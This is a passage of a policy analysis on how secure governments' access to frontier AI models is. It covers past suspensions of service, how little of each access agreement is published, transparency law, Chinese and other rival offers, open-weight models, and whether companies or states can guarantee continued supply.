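| New US models, UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | White House request to the companies | None reported | US agencies to test first | None | 17 days |
| OpenAI's API, China, July 2024 | OpenAI | About two weeks | Unsupported country | None | Not restored |
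| Claude, Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | None | Security risks of Chinese control | None | Not restored |
| Some Microsoft services, Israeli defence unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Not public | Mass surveillance of civilians | Not public | No restoration reported |
| Email, International Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | Disputed | Not public | US sanctions | Change of provider | No restoration reported |

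The two shortest interruptions ended because the US government changed its position. A court ended only one of the eight interruptions, through temporary relief. If civilian agencies had needed to wait for Lin's final judgment, they would have gone without Claude for six months instead of five weeks.

When published agreements give reasons for suspending access, as in OpenAI's national partnerships and Anthropic's vetted cyber access, the reasons mostly concern misconduct by the customer. Only the Israeli case in the table fits that description. In the others, the customer lost access because of its nationality or ownership, a sanctions list, a security concern about the model, or a dispute between the supplier and someone else.

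American procurement law has a more useful rule. Under ordinary federal contracts, as Tillipman explains, a supplier in a dispute with the government must usually keep working and claim money afterwards, so the government keeps its service during the dispute. The rule does not automatically cover the more flexible kind of agreement that the Pentagon reportedly signed with Anthropic, where the parties have to write it in. None of the published deals with foreign governments contains an equivalent. A treaty could make continued service the default until a tribunal has ruled, with a narrow exception for emergencies. The supplier's home state would also have to accept the rule, since it was responsible for both of the 2026 cut-offs that affected foreign governments.

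## Which terms have been made public

Officials have published the full text of only two of the ten agreements in the table below, both British. The public knows the others only through announcements, summaries, a newspaper's account or a reseller's sales page. A government negotiating for AI access can therefore seldom find out what other governments obtained or, most importantly, when their suppliers may cut them off.

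In the table, "none" means the full text is public and contains no such term. "Unseen" means the term may exist but does not appear in the sources listed in the last column. The Australian entry relies on a draft announcement that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom-of-information law.

| Agreement | What is public | Price | Duration | Quantity | Suspension | Liability | Checked against |
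|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | None | None | None | Either side may withdraw | None; not binding | Published text |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | No financial commitments | 36 months | None | Either side may withdraw | None; not binding | Published text |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Joint announcement | Unseen | Unseen | Size of site only | Unseen | Unseen | Both governments' statements |
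| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | Summaries | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Penalties and arbitration reported; amounts unseen | UAE embassy's summary; Chavez's reconstruction |
| OpenAI–Chile, November 2026 | Press account of the text | First stage free | None reported | No minimum purchase | Unseen | Not binding | *El Mercurio*'s account |
| OpenAI–Inception42, November 2026 | Announcement | Unseen | Five years | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Official Emirati account |
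| OpenAI–Malta, May 2026 | Announcement and users' terms | Unseen | 12 months per user | Unseen | Licence revocable; grounds unseen | Unseen | Users' terms; minister's answer in parliament |
| OpenAI–NEXTDC (Australia), December 2025 | Announcement | Unseen | Unseen | "Initial offtaker"; no amount | Unseen | Unseen | Draft announcement |
| OpenAI–GSA, August 2025 | Announcement and reseller's page | $1 per agency | One year | Unlimited advanced models for 60 days; other limits unseen | Unseen | Unseen | GSA's announcement; press account of reseller's page |
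| OpenAI–GSA, September 2026 | Announcement and standard clause | Half price for usage; no unit price | 27 months | No minimum spend | By the government, at any time | Up to 25% of an order, for decommissioning | OpenAI's announcement; GSA's AI clause |

The duration is public for half of these agreements, but the grounds on which the supplier may stop the service are not public for any of them. The last entry is the fullest because GSA's standard AI clause is public, although most agencies' orders are not. That entry assumes that the final version of the clause applies.

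### Britain's texts and the Emirati framework

Publishing the British memoranda made them easy to criticise and let outsiders check what followed. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the OpenAI text "very thin on detail", according to City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency*. Valliance, a consultancy, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the technology department what it had tried out under that memorandum. Seven months after the announcement, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the department's reply that it had tried out nothing. British officials were already using OpenAI's models without the memorandum, including GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to consultations, according to the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

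The US–UAE framework covers far more valuable goods, and much less of it is public. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* has four short paragraphs, and the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' document of the same title (2025) uses the same wording. Both refer to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them. The only deadline is 30 days for the governments to set up a working group, which first met ten months later.

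Other terms came out piecemeal. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports a White House announcement that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That term is therefore official, although the joint statement omits it. The annual chip quota has no such official status, and even the House Select Committee on China (2025) called it "reported" in a June letter to the commerce secretary. The committee also advised basing such agreements on computing power, because a fixed number of chips provides more capability each year. The American assurance of continued chip access appeared in an emailed State Department statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

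The July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register makes more public than the framework does. It lists the approved recipients, gives an expiry date for two of them, and sets out how other companies can apply. The Commerce Department will weigh their compliance record. But the rule justifies the licence-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework, so it implements a document that remains unpublished. In August 2026 two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked the commerce secretary for the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion. Their letter set a deadline of 2 September (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Meeks is the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so if he had to ask 15 months after the framework was announced, Congress had probably not received it.

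### What has surfaced of OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI lists Britain as a partner country, so the published British text means that one OpenAI for Countries agreement is fully public. The company evidently does not object in principle to publication, though the British text contains little that a competitor could use.

Chile's memorandum is the next best known, because a newspaper obtained it. In response to a parliamentary question, Malta's government refused to publish its agreement but offered to let one MP read it in private.

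The Australian freedom-of-information release includes OpenAI's draft press material and many emails about meeting times, but several other pages are blank except for the numbers of two exemptions. One exemption covers material the government received in confidence, and the other covers information that could lose commercial value if disclosed. It is unclear whether those pages discuss terms of access. The emails show that OpenAI sent officials a summary of its Australian plan "in strict confidence" on the morning before ministers were due to help announce it. In the draft press material, OpenAI says it "intends to be an initial offtaker" of the Sydney campus. It had used nearly the same phrase about Norway, where it later withdrew as a direct customer.

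### What the resellers' pages add

GSA's press releases for the 2025 deals gave the price and the advertised length. Agencies had to look at the website of Carahsoft, the reseller, to find out what would happen afterwards. The website gave some conditions for renewal but no prices, and it listed an earlier end date for the Google offer than GSA did.

A reseller has reason to post such details because it takes the orders. GSA had less reason, and it did not respond when FedScoop asked repeatedly about renewal plans in August 2026, a month before three of the offers were due to expire. The best clue to a renewal price was the rate in GSA's earlier contract, which became public only when a spokesperson answered a newspaper's question.

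### The Case-Zablocki Act

The Case-Zablocki Act may already require the United States to publish the UAE framework. Congress passed the Act in 1972 because presidents were making international agreements without telling it. The Act originally covered only binding agreements, but since September 2023 it has also covered "qualifying non-binding instruments" (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026). An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it.

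The Act requires the State Department to send Congress the texts every month and to publish most of them on its website within 120 days of their taking effect. It exempts classified texts from publication and does not cover non-binding instruments that the Pentagon or intelligence agencies make under their own authority. Unless an exemption applies, it seems the department must publish the UAE framework, whether or not it is binding. If the framework took effect when the two presidents unveiled the campus, the deadline passed in mid-September 2025.

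Under a 2023 rule in the Federal Register, the agency responsible for negotiating a non-binding deal first judges whether it is significant enough to report, and a senior US State Department official then approves the monthly list. The department's list for January 2026, *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), includes a joint fact sheet with Australia. By that standard, a framework for one of the world's largest AI campuses should also count as significant.

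The department also often reports and publishes agreements late. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that it reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments to Congress late between October 2023 and March 2025, and missed the deadline for posting on its website about half the time. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson 2026) describes how the department abruptly stopped posting texts in July 2025, when it laid off many employees. The UAE framework would have been due two months later. The department has since resumed posting, at least in part.

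Anderson's organisation, the legal publication Lawfare, sued the State Department in March 2026, and on 31 August a federal court let most of the case proceed. In the opinion, LAW.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), the court accepted that being denied a text that the law requires to be public is enough of an injury to sue over, but it allowed claims only about specific agreements, not about the department's general practice. CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare, lists unpublished defence and investment agreements with Saudi Arabia and Qatar from May 2025 but does not mention the UAE framework, so someone may have to sue specifically for that framework.

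Congress can get a text more quickly through a letter to the secretary of state under the Act. The senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee sent one in April 2025 about the detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the State Department submitted the text the next month. Meeks has the same power in the House, but he and Kamlager-Dove sent their August letter to the commerce secretary, so it did not trigger the Act.

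Saudi Arabia's AI deal with the United States should be an easier case. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, quotes a White House fact sheet from November 2025 about a memorandum giving the kingdom "access to world-leading American systems". The secretary of state signed an AI partnership with the Saudi foreign minister the next day, so his department cannot attribute any delay in publishing the text to another agency.

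The Act does not cover OpenAI's agreements with Chile or Malta, because the US government is not a party to them. It could cover a written American assurance to G42, since its definition of a non-binding instrument includes deals with foreign companies.

### Freedom of information and the UN Charter

Freedom-of-information laws cover contracts between companies and governments, but they have so far yielded facts about these deals, not the agreements themselves. The obstacles include commercial exemptions, cost and delay. When asked for every agreement it held with a list of named companies, several of them AI firms, Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport refused the whole request on cost grounds (*FOI2025/08916*, 2025). A request for one named document is more likely to succeed. Requests can also go unanswered. The State Department announced eleven new critical-minerals frameworks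 and memoranda in February 2026 without releasing the texts, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued after it received no response to its request.

Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A state cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before the International Court of Justice or any other UN body, although the agreement remains valid. The duty covers binding agreements between states, so the British memoranda and OpenAI's deals fall outside it. The US–UAE framework may be covered, because a document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the court treated the signed minutes of a meeting as an international agreement.

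A treaty guarantee of AI access would clearly have to be registered under Article 102 of the UN Charter. But its drafters could leave the price, quantity and service terms to contracts between companies and ministries, which nobody has to register. The public would then see the guarantee but not the terms that determine what it provides.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some terms secret. Iran's armed forces have published a map showing the location of Stargate UAE, and the hosts should not have to disclose how they protect it. Governments also value informality. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments offer flexibility "with minimal procedural or other requirements". Informal arrangements let officials begin working together before they agree on everything, and officials may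 write less down if they must publish it.

The commercial argument for keeping prices secret has some merit. A supplier that gives Malta a deep discount may not want Germany to demand the same one. If every price became public, the supplier might stop offering low prices to small or poor countries. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to offer discounts publicly, since both published the ones they gave the US government in 2026.

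Secrecy matters least when a promise is enforceable. Microsoft and G42 can take a dispute over their agreement to arbitration in London whether or not its terms are public. But most of the promises to governments in these deals are not binding, and a company keeps such a promise largely to protect its reputation. Outsiders who have not read the promise will not notice when the company breaks it.

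Keeping terms secret often hurts legislators, later governments and other states considering a similar offer more than it hurts the signatories. Those other states would be crucial under a forbearance treaty. A state deciding whether to give up frontier development would want to see how suppliers had treated the states that went first, and it could not compare their terms with its own offer if they were secret.

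### What could be published cheaply

Some supplier or government has already published most of the terms a treaty partner would want to see, without obvious harm:

- The duration: Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain and OpenAI's 2026 deal with GSA both have one.
- Who may use the technology, and how others can apply: the UAE export rule covers both.
- The customer's right to suspend, and a formula for liability: GSA's AI clause contains them. A supplier could publish its own grounds for suspension in the same way.
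- Whether the agreement is binding: the British memoranda settle this in a sentence.

Publishing the notice period and the guarantor's name would add two more lines and reveal nothing about a data centre's defences or a company's costs. Renewal prices are more sensitive, but Tillipman proposes requiring suppliers to disclose them before joining OneGov, which would at least treat every supplier alike.

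Exact volumes and unit prices are harder to publish. Governments could publish them as ranges, or in full after a year or two, when the models would be out of date. Until then, they could let a parliamentary committee read the full text in confidence, which would go further than Malta's offer to a single MP.

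## Offers from China and other states

China's government has published its AI offers to developing countries in full, but they contain few terms that a supplier would want to keep secret. Most describe cooperation without setting a quantity or price. China's open-weight models provide longer-lasting access than any of the American deals, although no agreement requires developers to release them.

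### China's plans for developing countries

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an AI capacity-building plan at the United Nations in September 2024. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) promised ten actions covering infrastructure, AI in industry, training, data and safety. Nearly 40 countries had already taken part in a workshop in Shanghai.

The plan, reproduced in full in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), is about as firm as OpenAI's memorandum with Britain. In nine of its ten actions, China declares itself "ready to" do something, such as build joint laboratories or cooperate on developing AI models. In the tenth, the government says it "will" hold training courses. The only pledge with a number is for ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, so an outsider could check little else.

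The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) followed in July 2025. Formally it is a publication of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its 13 points set no sums, quantities or deadlines. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries with infrastructure, laboratories and training, and to bring suppliers and buyers together. This is addressed to all the leading countries, so China would not break a promise of its own by doing nothing. The plan also supports the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but does not define the term. Each supplier state would presumably decide for itself what is sensitive, and a model that is very good at hacking would be an obvious candidate.

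On paper, China is more willing than OpenAI to help its partners develop AI themselves. OpenAI promised to maintain America's technological lead, whereas Wang offered joint work on models. This joint work is the most generous part of China's offer, but it would also be the hardest to fit into a forbearance treaty. A state that had agreed not to build frontier AI could accept Chinese training and laboratories for smaller systems, but not a joint frontier model.

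President Xi Jinping made more specific pledges in a July 2026 speech, including 5,000 places for developing countries on training programmes and seminars over five years (Xi, 2026). That is 1,000 places a year for well over a hundred countries. By comparison, about 32,000 people finished Malta's two-hour online course in under six months, although China's courses are presumably much longer.

Xi also promised centres for applying AI with six regional bodies, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU. The MAZU pledge is the closest of these to a promise of access, because it specifies a working system, a number of countries and a five-year period. It does not specify which countries will get MAZU, who will pay to run it or whether China will maintain it after the five years.

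### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

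A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's three priorities: capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. Any state can join, and the council may admit observers.

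The matching service could be the most useful part of WAICO for a government seeking access. It might, for example, introduce a health ministry to a Chinese model developer. But the ministry would still need a contract, and the developer would set the price and the grounds for ending access. WAICO has a more formal legal basis than any of OpenAI's national partnerships, because its members are joining by treaty. Yet neither the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the agreement nor SESEC's mentions a duty to supply anyone with a model or computing power. Article IV of the NPT likewise does not require a state to supply any particular nuclear technology.

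SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Adopting a supplier's standards can have a hidden cost, because a ministry that builds its systems around one country's standards will find it more expensive to switch to another's.

WAICO membership does not seem to prevent a state from dealing with American companies. Kazakhstan, a founding member, also belongs to OpenAI's education programme. Membership also does not protect a state from American export controls. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, and four months later the US Commerce Department introduced licence requirements on advanced chips for five countries, including these three.

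### Malaysia announces a Huawei project and disowns it

The best-known Chinese AI project abroad, in Malaysia, lasted about a day as a national programme. On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, helped launch what she called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. She said Malaysia would be the first country to use Huawei's Ascend AI chips in servers "at national scale", with 3,000 units by 2026 (Bloomberg report in Taipei Times, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek would make one of its models available.

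Skyvast, a Malaysian company, led the project in partnership with Huawei and Leadyo, a Chinese firm that validates chips. CRN Asia's *Skyvast's US$160 million AI infrastructure project draws govt clarification* reports that Skyvast's consortium put US$100 million into cloud infrastructure and a "Malaysia-China Trusted Data Zone", and US$60 million into chips, starting with 500 units in 2025. If the US$60 million was meant to pay for all 3,000 units, each would have cost about US$20,000. The reports do not cover how long Huawei would support the chips or what would happen if it stopped.

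Teo said that the first cloud hosted a DeepSeek model on eight Ascend chips at launch, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. That is too little capacity for a country, though it might serve an office.

The US Commerce Department had warned six days earlier that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said the administration had eased its predecessor's chip restrictions "just in time". Malay Mail (2025) reported that Malaysian officials withdrew Teo's remarks within a day of the launch without explaining why. A Huawei spokesman then denied that the company had sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. His denial is hard to reconcile with Teo's eight chips, unless they were on loan or came through another company.

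Malaysia's trade ministry said the government had not developed, supported or managed the Skyvast-Huawei AI project. The ministry described it as a private initiative outside any agreement between governments (Free Malaysia Today, *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry*, 2025). It also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies in line with national interests" (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim called the country "fiercely independent".

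Many observers attributed the reversal to American pressure. The magazine Domino Theory counted it as an upside of Trump's technology policy. The timing supports this reading, and Malaysia had a lot to lose because its data-centre industry relies heavily on Nvidia's chips. Fortune (2025) suggested that Washington might be forcing buyers to choose between Nvidia and Huawei.

No public evidence shows that an American official threatened Malaysia, and the trade ministry's account could be true. Skyvast was a private company, and a deputy minister may have overstated the government's part in its project. More likely, Malaysian officials saw the reaction to the speech in Washington and decided that a small project was not worth the risk. If so, the United States influenced Malaysia's choice of supplier without ordering anything. A treaty that protected recipients only from formal orders would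 not cover this kind of pressure.

Malaysia's government disowned the project without obtaining a promise of American chips. The licence requirements of November 2026 showed that its access to those chips was not secure.

### What open weights guarantee

DeepSeek's contribution to the Malaysian project had one advantage that none of the American contracts offers, because nobody can remotely withdraw an open-weight model that a government has downloaded. The government can keep running it during a trade dispute, under sanctions, or after the developer goes bankrupt.

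A government that holds a copy of the weights can still lose the support and hardware it needs to use them. The developer can stop publishing new versions, fixing faults and answering questions. The chips will wear out, and their replacements may need an American licence or depend on Huawei's production. If the government runs the model on a rented cloud, the cloud company can cut off its access. Full protection would therefore require a copy of the weights, the right hardware, spare parts and staff who can maintain the system without the developer.

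Two Chinese model launches in autumn 2026 show that developers choose whether to release weights. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released its weights on 4 November. Alibaba has published many open-weight models, but Bloomberg reported that it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without releasing the weights. A government that had relied on Alibaba's earlier open releases would have no right to demand the new model's weights.

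A developer can also decide what an open model can do. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web. The model's predecessor scored 33 per cent. The change probably matters little to a school or a tax office, but a cyber agency that wanted the model to find flaws in the agency's own systems would notice the reduced ability.

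The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest models American companies sell. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December 2026, as Sebastian Raschka noted that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so the full gap is wider.

Most public services can tolerate a delay of some months, but the delay stays that short only while developers keep publishing weights. A state that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro today and received nothing more would have a model more than two years old by the end of 2028. Open weights therefore protect a state well against losing existing services but give it little assurance of keeping up with newer models.

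Open-weight models also pose a problem for a forbearance treaty. Anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it further, and the treaty would restrict training. Supplier states might accept this for an older model but refuse it for one like Claude Mythos Preview. As a compromise, they could supply the newest models through a hosted service and deposit the weights with a third party, which would release them to the recipient if the service was wrongly cut off. The supplier would then have a duty to provide lasting access, whereas Moonshot and Alibaba can decide for each new model whether to release the weights.

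### Emirati and European suppliers

Some countries that buy American technology also offer AI to others. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced US$1 billion for AI projects in Africa, to support digital infrastructure and public services. The money might help a government that could not otherwise afford AI, but the announcement gave no African state a right to a particular model or amount of computing power.

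Such an offer can still leave a country dependent on American technology, as an earlier Emirati project in Kenya shows. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a US$1 billion package under a letter of intent with Kenya's information ministry. G42 and its partners were to build a geothermal-powered data centre to run Microsoft's Azure cloud. Kenya would have gained another investor, but the cloud company and the chips would still have been American. G42 also has obligations to the US government, so its customers cannot treat it as a fully independent alternative.

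Mistral, a French developer, offers more independence. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company under which Mistral's models run on infrastructure that France controls. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models. Because it is a French company, an order like the one Anthropic received from the US Commerce Department would not directly bind it. But it trains its models on Nvidia chips, so American export policy could still affect its future models.

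Mistral's agreement is with its own government, which can protect and regulate the company. A foreign customer would depend on France's goodwill, much as Anthropic's foreign customers depend on that of the United States. Mistral would be most useful to such a customer as a second supplier alongside an American one, because France and the United States are unlikely to cut off the same country at the same time.

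### How the offers compare with the American deals

| Offer | Who pays | Main conditions | Who can stop it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's training places and MAZU | China, apparently | None stated | China | Plans and speeches |
| Skyvast project, Malaysia | Private consortium; US$160 million announced | Not public | Huawei, for chips and support; nobody, for a downloaded model | Press accounts |
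| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Free to download; the user pays for computing | The model's licence | Nobody, for the copy; Moonshot, for new versions | The weights |
| OpenAI's national partnerships | Varies by country | OpenAI's rules on use and security | OpenAI and the US government | Mostly announcements; the British text in full |
| UAE campus | G42 pays for the buildings; the UAE also invests in the US | Audits, monitoring and limits on Chinese technology | The operators and the US government | Short joint statements and the export rule |

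In its published offers, China seems to demand less of recipients than the United States does. The 2024 and 2025 plans do not require a government to invest in Chinese data centres or break with American suppliers. Wang said that AI should not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony or seeking unfair advantages". But these are general plans, while the American conditions come from deals for large quantities of valuable chips. A contract for 100,000 Huawei chips might well have stricter terms than these plans do.

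China's government discloses its principles well but its contracts badly. The 13 points of its action plan are public, but only parts of the Skyvast project's terms became public, through the launch and the press. Disclosure of OpenAI's partnerships follows much the same pattern.

### Do rival offers improve the terms?

Fortune provides some of the most direct evidence that a rival offer can help recipients. The day after Teo's speech, Sacks shared reports of it to defend the administration's decision to drop its predecessor's chip rule. He was using the prospect of Huawei selling to Malaysia to argue in Washington for letting more countries buy American chips. But he had already won that argument, since the Commerce Department had announced the decision six days before the speech.

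The UAE's experience is stronger evidence. G42's ties to Chinese suppliers gave the company something to trade for American chips. But the UAE also had investment and wartime help to offer, so it's impossible to tell how much the Chinese alternative contributed.

Competition among American companies has a clearer effect on price. US agencies obtained cheap AI from four suppliers at once, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could use OpenAI's models while it waited for Anthropic's. Neither needed a Chinese supplier. A state that wants better commercial terms may therefore gain more from a second American or European supplier than from threatening to use a Chinese one.

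The evidence against the claim comes mainly from states with less to offer. Malaysia disowned its Chinese project and faced new chip restrictions 18 months later. Reports on Chile's agreement with OpenAI do not suggest that Chile used a Chinese offer to obtain a fixed term or a remedy for lost access. A rival offer is useful in bargaining only if the recipient could plausibly accept it, and American pressure can make accepting it too risky.

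Rivalry also encourages suppliers to demand exclusivity. G42 had to give up Chinese technology to get American chips, which left it with fewer alternatives if the Americans stopped supplying it. A recipient may thus get better terms at signing but lose the bargaining power it would need at renewal. A treaty that included both the United States and China could forbid suppliers from making access to one country's AI conditional on rejecting the other's. Under such a rule, Malaysia could have kept its eight Huawei chips and continued to buy from Nvidia.

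## Companies and states as guarantors

A treaty could forbid suppliers from demanding exclusivity, but someone would have to guarantee that promise, and every other promise about access, for several decades. The obvious candidates are the companies that make the models and the states that regulate them. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so no company has a long record of supplying such services.

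### What a company can promise

A company decides which models it sells, when it retires them and how much computing power it reserves for a customer. It can commit to all of this in a contract, and a court can order it to pay damages if it breaks the contract. It can also promise not to suspend the service at will. As far as their public terms show, none of OpenAI's national partnerships includes that promise, although a reliable supplier would give up very little by making it.

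But a company cannot promise an export licence or promise to disobey its own government. Four of the eight interruptions compared earlier resulted from decisions by US officials, and a fifth from US sanctions. A supplier's guarantee would have done little to help the customer in most of these cases, although Anthropic sued over the orders of February 2026 and won back access for civilian agencies.

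A company also cannot guarantee that it will exist in 30 years. Under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company may, with the court's approval, abandon contracts that both sides are still performing. The customer can claim damages, but usually has to share whatever money is left with other creditors. An exception dating from 1988 lets a customer that has licensed intellectual property keep using it in the form it had when the bankruptcy began, but would not give the customer a right to the next model. A ministry that had licensed a model's weights could probably rely on this exception, but one that only sent requests through an API probably could not.

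### What a state can promise

The supplier's home state can guarantee against the risks that a company cannot, because the state issues the licences, imposes the sanctions and gives the orders. It will probably also outlast most AI companies. But the US government does not make frontier models, so to honour a promise of access it would have to buy the service from a company and pass it on, order a company to supply it, or pay compensation. Even the US government needs time to change supplier. When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it allowed itself up to six months to find a replacement.

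Britain has some recent experience of relying on both companies and a foreign state. Its government agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, when Microsoft and others also announced investments. By February 2026 the deal had been suspended, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told MPs that the company's investment "continues irrespective" of the deal. Jonathan Legh-Smith of UKQuantum, an industry association, said it was hard to advance work on standards between the two countries' official laboratories "because people are instructed not to engage". He could still make plans with his counterpart in American industry.

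In this case the companies were steadier than the governments, but Microsoft was doing what it wanted to do anyway, and nobody had ordered it to stop. A few weeks after Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland, the MP Charlie Maynard asked whether Britain should worry about depending on American technology. Milward replied that Microsoft's data centres are "not on wheels" and that the US government has its own interest in exporting digital services. Having data centres that cannot be moved protects Britain if Microsoft loses interest, but it would not help much if Washington ordered Microsoft to switch off the services they run.

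### Microsoft's European promises

Microsoft has made the firmest private commitment to deal with such an order. In April 2025 it promised that if any government ordered it "to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", it would contest the order by every legal means, including in court. It said it would write this promise into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would make the promise binding on Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. It also promised to appoint European partners to keep services running if a court ever required it to suspend them, and to store copies of its code in Switzerland that those partners would have the legal right to use.

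The promise obliges Microsoft to fight in court, but not to keep the service running while judges decide. When Anthropic sued over the president's order of February 2026, it got its first injunction 27 days after the order. Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the continuity arrangements would follow "if we ever find ourselves losing". A ministry might therefore go without service between the order and the handover to a European partner. Microsoft's announcement does not mention compensation for that period, although it does mention an earlier promise to compensate customers whose data the company discloses in violation of EU law.

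The announcement also does not extend the commitment to regional governments or to international bodies such as the International Criminal Court. It covers Microsoft's code but does not mention model weights, and Microsoft could presumably deposit other developers' weights only with their consent. A European partner could therefore end up running a complete cloud without a frontier model. A ministry using Anthropic's Fable 5 through Microsoft's cloud in June 2026 would have lost access because Anthropic disabled the model, and Microsoft would have had no order addressed to it that it could contest.

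No government is publicly known to have ordered Microsoft to suspend its European cloud, so the promise remains untested. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account, but this was not a test because the case concerned one person and the United States had imposed the sanctions two months before Microsoft made the promise.

flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* argues that this is exactly the problem. The blog's author thinks Microsoft has promised to fight a continental shutdown, which has never happened, while leaving individual customers exposed to sanctions. The post also points out that such sanctions apply "notwithstanding" any earlier contract. The author is not a lawyer and wrongly dates the promise to a year after Khan's case, but both objections are sound. Microsoft's contract could require it to challenge an order that it must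 obey in the meantime.

Some of Microsoft's newer products depend less on winning in court. In October 2026 it announced that Foundry Local, which runs AI models on a customer's own hardware, would become generally available in November and could work fully offline (Stanciuc, 2026, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*). Customers can also keep the master key to their data on hardware they own, and a European partner will oversee remote logins by Microsoft's engineers. For a state worried about being cut off, a system that already runs without a connection is better than a promise to sue. But it can only run models that developers let customers install, and American developers have seldom allowed this for their best ones. Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic delivered to the Pentagon, is an exception.

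### The American exports programme

The US government now promotes AI exports through a programme that President Trump created by executive order on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department launched it that October as the American AI Exports Program, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. By November 2026 the department had renamed it the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

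The American AI Exports Program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for the teams of companies that offer them. Each team needs an "anchor member", a US company without a foreign parent. Models must generally come from companies that are at least 51 per cent American-owned. The rules are looser for open-weight models, but exclude any from "countries of concern", a category that includes China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the models or most of the hardware for its own country's package, which would leave part of the system under that country's law.

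The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026) reported in July that companies had submitted 78 applications. The Commerce Department named the first 33 teams on 16 November, including one led by Salesforce, a business software company. American diplomats will present foreign buyers with a "menu" of the packages. The chosen packages may also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single foreign deal without offering the whole stack.

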